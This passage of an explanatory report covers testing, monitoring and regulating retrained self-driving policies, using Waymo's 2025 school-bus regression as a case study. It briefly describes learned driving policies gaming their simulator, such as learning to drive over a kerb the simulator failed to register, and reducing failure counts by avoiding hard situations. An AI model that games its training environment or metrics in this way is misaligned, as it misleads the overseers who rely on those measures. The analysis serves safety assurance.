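Deciding whether to release a model also takes a more accurate simulator than comparing two versions does. A simulator that doubles every policy's crash rate still ranks the policies correctly, so it can identify the better one. It can't show whether that policy is safe enough, because that depends on the actual crash rate. The survey that shares the Shanghai monograph's title likewise distinguishes a correct ranking from a reliable threshold for release.

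### How many miles does it take?

In a staged release, a few cars get the new version first, so a fault affects fewer people before someone notices it. How rare a fault this can rule out depends on how far those cars drive. If an event happens at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent, so

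$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

A developer therefore needs about three million miles without an event to rule out a rate above one per million miles. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million miles, and if two occur, to 6.3 million. The formula also applies only if someone notices every event. If monitoring misses half of them, the developer needs six million miles without a detected event.

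NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the whole fleet would cover three million miles in a week and a half, but a first stage with 5 per cent of the cars would need 30 weeks. A one-week stage of that size would have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once per million miles.

Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one takes even more driving. Suppose the old version has one event per million miles and the new one has two. The developer needs about 25 million miles with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard test at the 5 per cent level.

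A fault introduced by retraining would probably occur where the new policy plans a noticeably different path from the old one, which may be in, say, 2 per cent of miles. Most of the old version's miles therefore seem relevant to the new version, but they don't shorten its road test. To rule out that the changed miles add one event per million miles overall, the developer needs 60,000 event-free miles of the changed kind. Collecting them in ordinary driving takes three million miles, the same distance the test would need without the old evidence.

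Developers can shorten testing in simulation by running the new policy on logs from the old one, finding the moments where their plans differ, and starting the simulated tests there. They then need 60,000 simulated miles instead of three million, if the simulator is accurate enough. But this search covers only situations that the old policy reached. It could miss a fault that begins with a small drift and becomes dangerous only in new positions, for the same reason that open-loop tests miss such faults. How much the old policy's miles should count as evidence for the new one therefore depends on how well the developer can find everything that has changed.

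### Checking the plan on the road

A separate check on the planned path can reject a bad plan whatever caused it. For example, a policy may have learned to drive over a kerb because the simulator didn't register contact, but a check with accurate data on the real kerb can still reject that path. Waymo describes a check of this kind in its cars.

In the adapted openpilot model, a hand-written rule meant to keep the car from hitting the vehicle in front cut the number of scenes with a front collision from 76 to 15. But the rule relies on the original model's estimate of where that vehicle is, so it can't help when the model fails to detect the vehicle.

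Suppose a policy makes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 miles and the check misses one such plan in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan gets through once per million miles. If half of the dangerous plans occur because the policy and the check both rely on a camera model that missed an object, one gets through about every 20,000 miles. Running the check on separate software is therefore much less useful unless it also has its own way of detecting objects.

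The check also affects the next training round. When it replaces a bad plan, the log shows a safe drive, so a developer who looks only at what the car did will miss the policy's mistake. Developers can avoid this by recording each rejected plan as a policy failure. If the policy also practises in simulation with the check switched on, it may learn to depend on the check, as Qwen-Drive's gains depended on a particular controller.

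### Monitoring, rollback and keeping cars off the road

Waymo monitors performance after release to check whether it meets the metrics used to approve the release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). This can show that a simulation overestimated performance. If the metrics leave something out, such as distance from the kerb, the monitoring will miss it too.

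When monitoring finds a fault that came with the latest release, the quickest remedy may be to put the previous version back. This also removes the new version's improvements, including those to safety. In the fleet loop, a rollback restores the old policy $\pi_k$ but leaves the data $D_{k+1}$ unchanged. Unless the developer removes the faulty version's logs or corrects their targets, the next training run can bring the fault back. A rollback also can't undo habits that pedestrians have picked up in the meantime.

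If no version handles a situation well, the developer can keep the cars away from it. Waymo stopped driving on US freeways in November 2026, after several incidents in construction zones led California to bar its cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. Such a restriction protects people immediately, but the fleet then records no driverless driving on freeways, so the developer needs test tracks, simulation or cars with human drivers to find out whether the remedy works.

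### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or extends a stop sign. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin and Atlanta. One car came out of a side street and turned left around the front of a bus while students were getting off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. After that change, a car stopping or stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room.

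This was a regression caused by two parts of the system interacting. Waymo's earlier mileage couldn't have ruled it out because, according to the filing, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, after the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If Waymo followed its published procedure, the release met all twelve criteria despite the fault. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether the new prediction method came from retraining on fleet logs, so the case isn't evidence that feedback between policy and data produced the fault.

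Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September, and the first event it later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. Even a longer first stage might have missed the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. If a tenth of the fleet had driven with the release for four weeks before the broad deployment, the chance of no citation would have been about 50 per cent. Citations also undercount the behaviour, because someone has to record the car passing the bus.

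The onboard safeguards were of limited use because the cars broke the law without hitting anyone. Waymo says that no collisions occurred and that its system for detecting and avoiding people stayed fully functional while the cars passed the buses. A check for collisions alone would have approved many of these plans.

Waymo's field monitoring did find the fault. It picked up the 22 September event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Installation finished eight weeks after the first known event. Going by NHTSA's estimate, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. The filing describes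 this new release but doesn't mention a return to the software from before August, which Waymo says didn't show the behaviour.

People outside the company were also counting violations, which cameras on Austin's buses recorded. A media report about the car that drove around a bus led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. On 20 November, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) told Waymo in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that it had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo said that software updates were in place. In one of those five, the car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

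Some of the five may involve cars that didn't have the fix yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. A staged release limits the harm from a bad update but also delays a good one. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but according to The Texas Tribune (2026), Waymo refused.

Waymo said in December that it believed its November software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles and involved no new repair because they all already had the update.

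The same month, Waymo collected data with the school district. Waymo brought two cars and the district brought seven buses from different manufacturers, according to testimony published by the Oregon Legislature. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company was gathering data on different lighting patterns and conditions, Medill on the Hill (2026) reports. A fleet needs this kind of targeted collection when its own triggers haven't supplied enough examples, but Waymo hasn't published how much the data improved its cars.

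Violations continued in the meantime. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes one on 19 December, in which a car slowed for an adult and a child but didn't stop completely. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". If Waymo retrains only between releases, a ticket can't change how any of its cars drives until the next release.

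At least one of the later violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop.

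Asking a person is a reasonable safeguard when the software is unsure, but here the person overrode a car that had already done the right thing. The wrong answer could also harm later training if a developer used it as a label, although nothing suggests that Waymo did.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. It wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025, and that it would look for their causes. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

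Both statements can be true, because the August release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if they had become much less frequent. In Austin, the district found 19 violations in about three months up to 20 November and had issued 25 tickets by early March, so most of those came before or around the time of the fix. NHTSA's count must include many incidents from other places, or of kinds that the district didn't ticket. For example, the agency's definition covers passing a bus that is only preparing to load passengers.

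Waymo's record since March is better evidence of improvement than the opinions it gave in December. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have recorded about 30 over 20 school weeks. But Waymo's statement covers only citations, and a car can also avoid citations by keeping away from school buses, just as a policy can reduce its failures by not turning left.

The causes of most incidents after the fix aren't public. A known kind of violation continued after an update that Waymo had validated, but it isn't clear whether the original fault persisted, the update missed related faults, or more remote workers gave wrong answers. To tell whether the cars improved, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

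## What do standards and law require of a driving model that is retrained?

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval for a new driving model, so NHTSA questioned Waymo about school buses only after the faulty release was on the road. The EU, the UK, Japan and many other places use *type approval* instead. An authority examines a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, and a later change to the approved software can reopen the approval.

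| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What a new version of the policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted, but its duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and won't apply directly to type-approved cars | Nothing directly |
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | Binding where countries apply it, including the EU | A recorded check of whether the update affects an approved system |
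| UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance | Binding on approvals granted under it | An extended or new approval if the change affects what the authority approved |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | Not yet in force | Audited safety management; governments are still discussing thresholds for updates |
| US federal law | Binding | No prior approval, but a recall if the maker or NHTSA finds a safety defect |
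| Chinese rules on updates | Binding | A filing beforehand, and approval if the update changes automated driving |
| ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Fresh analysis and evidence |

### The AI Act's clause on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on the hazard of feedback. *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, covers high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they are on sale or in use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also take measures against any such "feedback loops" that remain.

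Even if the article applied to cars, it isn't clear that this wording would cover a car fleet. A policy retrained only between releases has fixed weights on the road. On a narrow reading, each release is a finished system that has stopped learning, while on a broader one the product keeps learning through its updates. The narrow reading would exempt the way developers retrain in practice, even though the feedback between the fleet's policy and its data is the same under either reading.

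The word "biased" is also difficult to apply. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) quotes the Commission's definition of algorithmic bias as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". A habit of passing 20 cm from the kerb is systematic and repeatable. It is harder to say whether it is unfair, though a lawyer might argue that it disadvantages cyclists. Deman's paper, a student thesis about discrimination rather than road safety, concludes that ambiguous wording leaves the Act's effectiveness uncertain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in Article 15.

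For cars, these questions are mostly hypothetical. Under Article 2(2) of the Act (reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory), only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval. Article 15 isn't one of those articles. However, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules, so a duty on feedback loops could still apply to cars through those rules.

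The EU AI Act's high-risk duties haven't started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. Even after those dates, Article 15 won't directly bind a type-approved car.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), the sector law for driverless cars, sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended it in March 2026. UN regulations can also become part of EU type approval, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a legislative proposal.

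### When retraining reopens an approval

The general rule on software changes is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on international vehicle rules. The regulation requires a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether the new software affects anything that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

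The regulation also requires that a car be able to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. This safeguard is narrower than the rollback described earlier because it doesn't cover a retrained policy that installs correctly but then drives worse.

The UN's experts regard retraining as a software change. A UN document on AI in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, rules out incremental learning in the field for regulated safety systems. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and verify again, have reassessed, and distribute under Regulation 156. The document describes how the rules apply and doesn't itself create any duties. The UN group on AI plans to submit its reference document in June 2027.

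At a UN meeting in September 2022, the international carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software is subject to approval if the software is relevant to type approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). OICA's position does not settle how much the authority must re-examine. If engineers add 10,000 clips of narrow streets and retrain, every weight may change slightly, while the driving changes noticeably in only a few places. The authority therefore cannot tell from the number of new clips or changed weights which parts of the driving to re-examine.

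UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) adds rules for systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. Authorities assess these systems through an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring by the manufacturer once the cars are in use. An annex sets out how to judge whether simulations used as evidence are credible. Each approved system can also carry a software identification number, which links a car's software to its approval but doesn't identify the logs used to train the policy.

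The regulation's introduction describes inattentive supervisors in almost the same terms as the earlier example of takeovers. The better the system, the more drivers tend to trust it and the less they supervise. The car must therefore monitor their hands, their eyes or both, warn them, and stop if they don't respond. According to the introduction, such monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking of something else, so a manufacturer could comply fully and still collect takeover data that understates the policy's errors.

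The definition of a "safety-critical occurrence" has a similar gap. It covers only collisions that happen while the system is switched on and either leave someone needing medical assistance or trigger an airbag or similar protection. The regulation has a broader category for other safety-related events, but a smooth pass 20 cm from the kerb falls into it only if someone recognises the pass as a safety problem.

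### The new UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 171 doesn't cover cars that drive themselves without supervision. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for such cars. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of parties at 62, so at least 13 would have to object to block it. The regulation binds nobody until the objection period ends in late January 2027, and afterwards it won't bind parties that opt out.

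The forum also approved the same rules under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), that version requires each country to start its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, or to explain in writing why it can't. It does not directly bind manufacturers.

Both versions rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the heart of the new approach. A safety case suits a model that changes often, because the manufacturer can revise the argument when the evidence changes,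 but the outcome depends on which hazards the manufacturer thought to include. An auditor could reasonably ask for a section on feedback between the fleet and its training data, and for figures such as the number of left turns attempted by each version.

The January draft of the rules requires automated cars to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US auto industry's main lobby group, objects that nobody has defined that driver in measurable terms. The objection is fair, but the standard makes it easier to spot a retrained model's slow drift over several releases, because it compares each release with human driving rather than with the previous release.

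The draft also requires manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, down to the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance calls this far too prescriptive and wants authorities to look at the simulator's outputs instead. It is probably right on this point, because a well-qualified team could still build a simulator in which one kind of kerb fails to register contact, and the policy would learn to exploit that flaw in training. Checking the situations that the policy reaches after training is more useful, and the check has to be repeated when retraining leads the policy into new situations.

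After release, manufacturers must report certain events to the authorities. Under the draft, an event can be reportable if someone is injured and needs medical attention, or if a car needs towing. The Alliance fears a flood of trivial reports, for example about someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy. Such thresholds are also too narrow, since they would miss a fleet that passed stopped school buses for weeks without injuring anyone or needing a tow truck.

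### The United States and China

In the United States, a developer can send retrained driving software to its cars without NHTSA's approval, but a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and remedy the defect free of charge, even if the remedy is an update that the cars have already installed. NHTSA can also investigate and, after hearing from the manufacturer, order a recall. A standing order from the agency requires crash reports for automated driving.

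States issue the permits for driverless fleets, so they can act against them faster than federal regulators can. California, for example, barred Waymo from its freeways. A state can take the cars off the road at once by suspending a permit, while a federal recall requires the company to fix a defect.

The Alliance argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to review safety cases before release. NHTSA is revising its guidance on automated driving and may add chapters on safety management, but the guidance is voluntary. The comment period is open until 31 July 2027.

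China requires more before an update. Under a February 2025 notice from the industry ministry and the market regulator, manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry first and get its approval for any that change automated driving functions. The market regulator can order a recall if a manufacturer doesn't act on a defect. On 30 July 2026, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN forum that the national rule follows the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

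GB 44721 specifies how a car must bring itself to a safe stop, for instance when a human fails to take over. This protects people when the software detects that it can't continue, but a policy that has learned to drive too close to the kerb doesn't detect a problem and keeps driving.

### What the voluntary standards add

The engineering standards cover training in more detail than most of the law does. ISO/PAS 8800, the source of the data set targets discussed earlier, treats a data set as having its own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. It also covers monitoring in operation and keeping the safety argument valid when the model or its surroundings change.

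ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera model misreading a low kerb. Developers who follow it look for unknown hazardous situations before release and in the field, and may return to the analysis when they find a new one. The standard is a natural fit for errors that a driving model learns from its simulator or reward.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case with independent assessment. Developers attach measurable indicators to the safety case's claims so that field data can disprove them. When the product changes, developers reconsider the affected claims. If the safety case claims that cars keep 40 cm from the kerb on streets with cyclists, the fleet's average drift would disprove that claim even with no crashes. But UL 4600 doesn't dictate which indicators developers choose.

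None of these documents binds a developer by itself, but a contract, a regulator or a court may treat them as a measure of good practice. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, identifies ISO 24089 as the standard closest to Regulation 156 for software updates.

### Should someone reassess every significant retraining?

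The case for reassessment is that a retrained policy is, in effect, a new driver. Evidence about the old version doesn't automatically carry over, and the developer's tests may have the same blind spots as the training loop that produced the fault. The Alliance replies that long reviews would keep safer software off the road, that heavy documentation can freeze specifications, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal it. The Alliance supports safety cases and urged the United States to back the global rules, but it wants regulators to audit documents and act after release rather than approve each system beforehand.

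Both sides are describing real costs, and a rough calculation shows what separates them. Let $p$ be the share of releases that contain a serious new fault, $c$ the share of those faults that a review would catch, and $H$ the number of injuries such a fault causes before someone stops it. Let $B$ be the number of injuries that the average release would have prevented during the weeks it spends in review. Review does more good than harm if

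$$p\,c\,H > B.$$

Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault that would injure 20 people, and the delay for review causes one injury per release. A review is then worthwhile only if it catches more than half of the faults. An authority with its own scenarios might catch that many, but one that reruns the developer's tests in the developer's simulator probably wouldn't. The Alliance also wants companies to be able to use internal reviewers who are organisationally separate, but this separation helps little if the reviewers depend on the same critic that trained the policy.

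The delay matters less if the cars can avoid the situation in question during the review. An urgent fix could also be released first and reviewed afterwards, although that requires a reliable way to tell a fix from a change that only looks like one. The August 2025 release that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses was an ordinary improvement to prediction.

The AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, but it contains a possible compromise. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the original assessment. For a driving policy, the agreed limits on these changes would have to concern behaviour, such as clearance from the kerb or the rate of declined left turns, because a limit on the amount of new training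 data would do little to constrain how the car drives.

UN negotiators still list "system updates and thresholds" as an open item for the next phase of the automated-driving rules. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.
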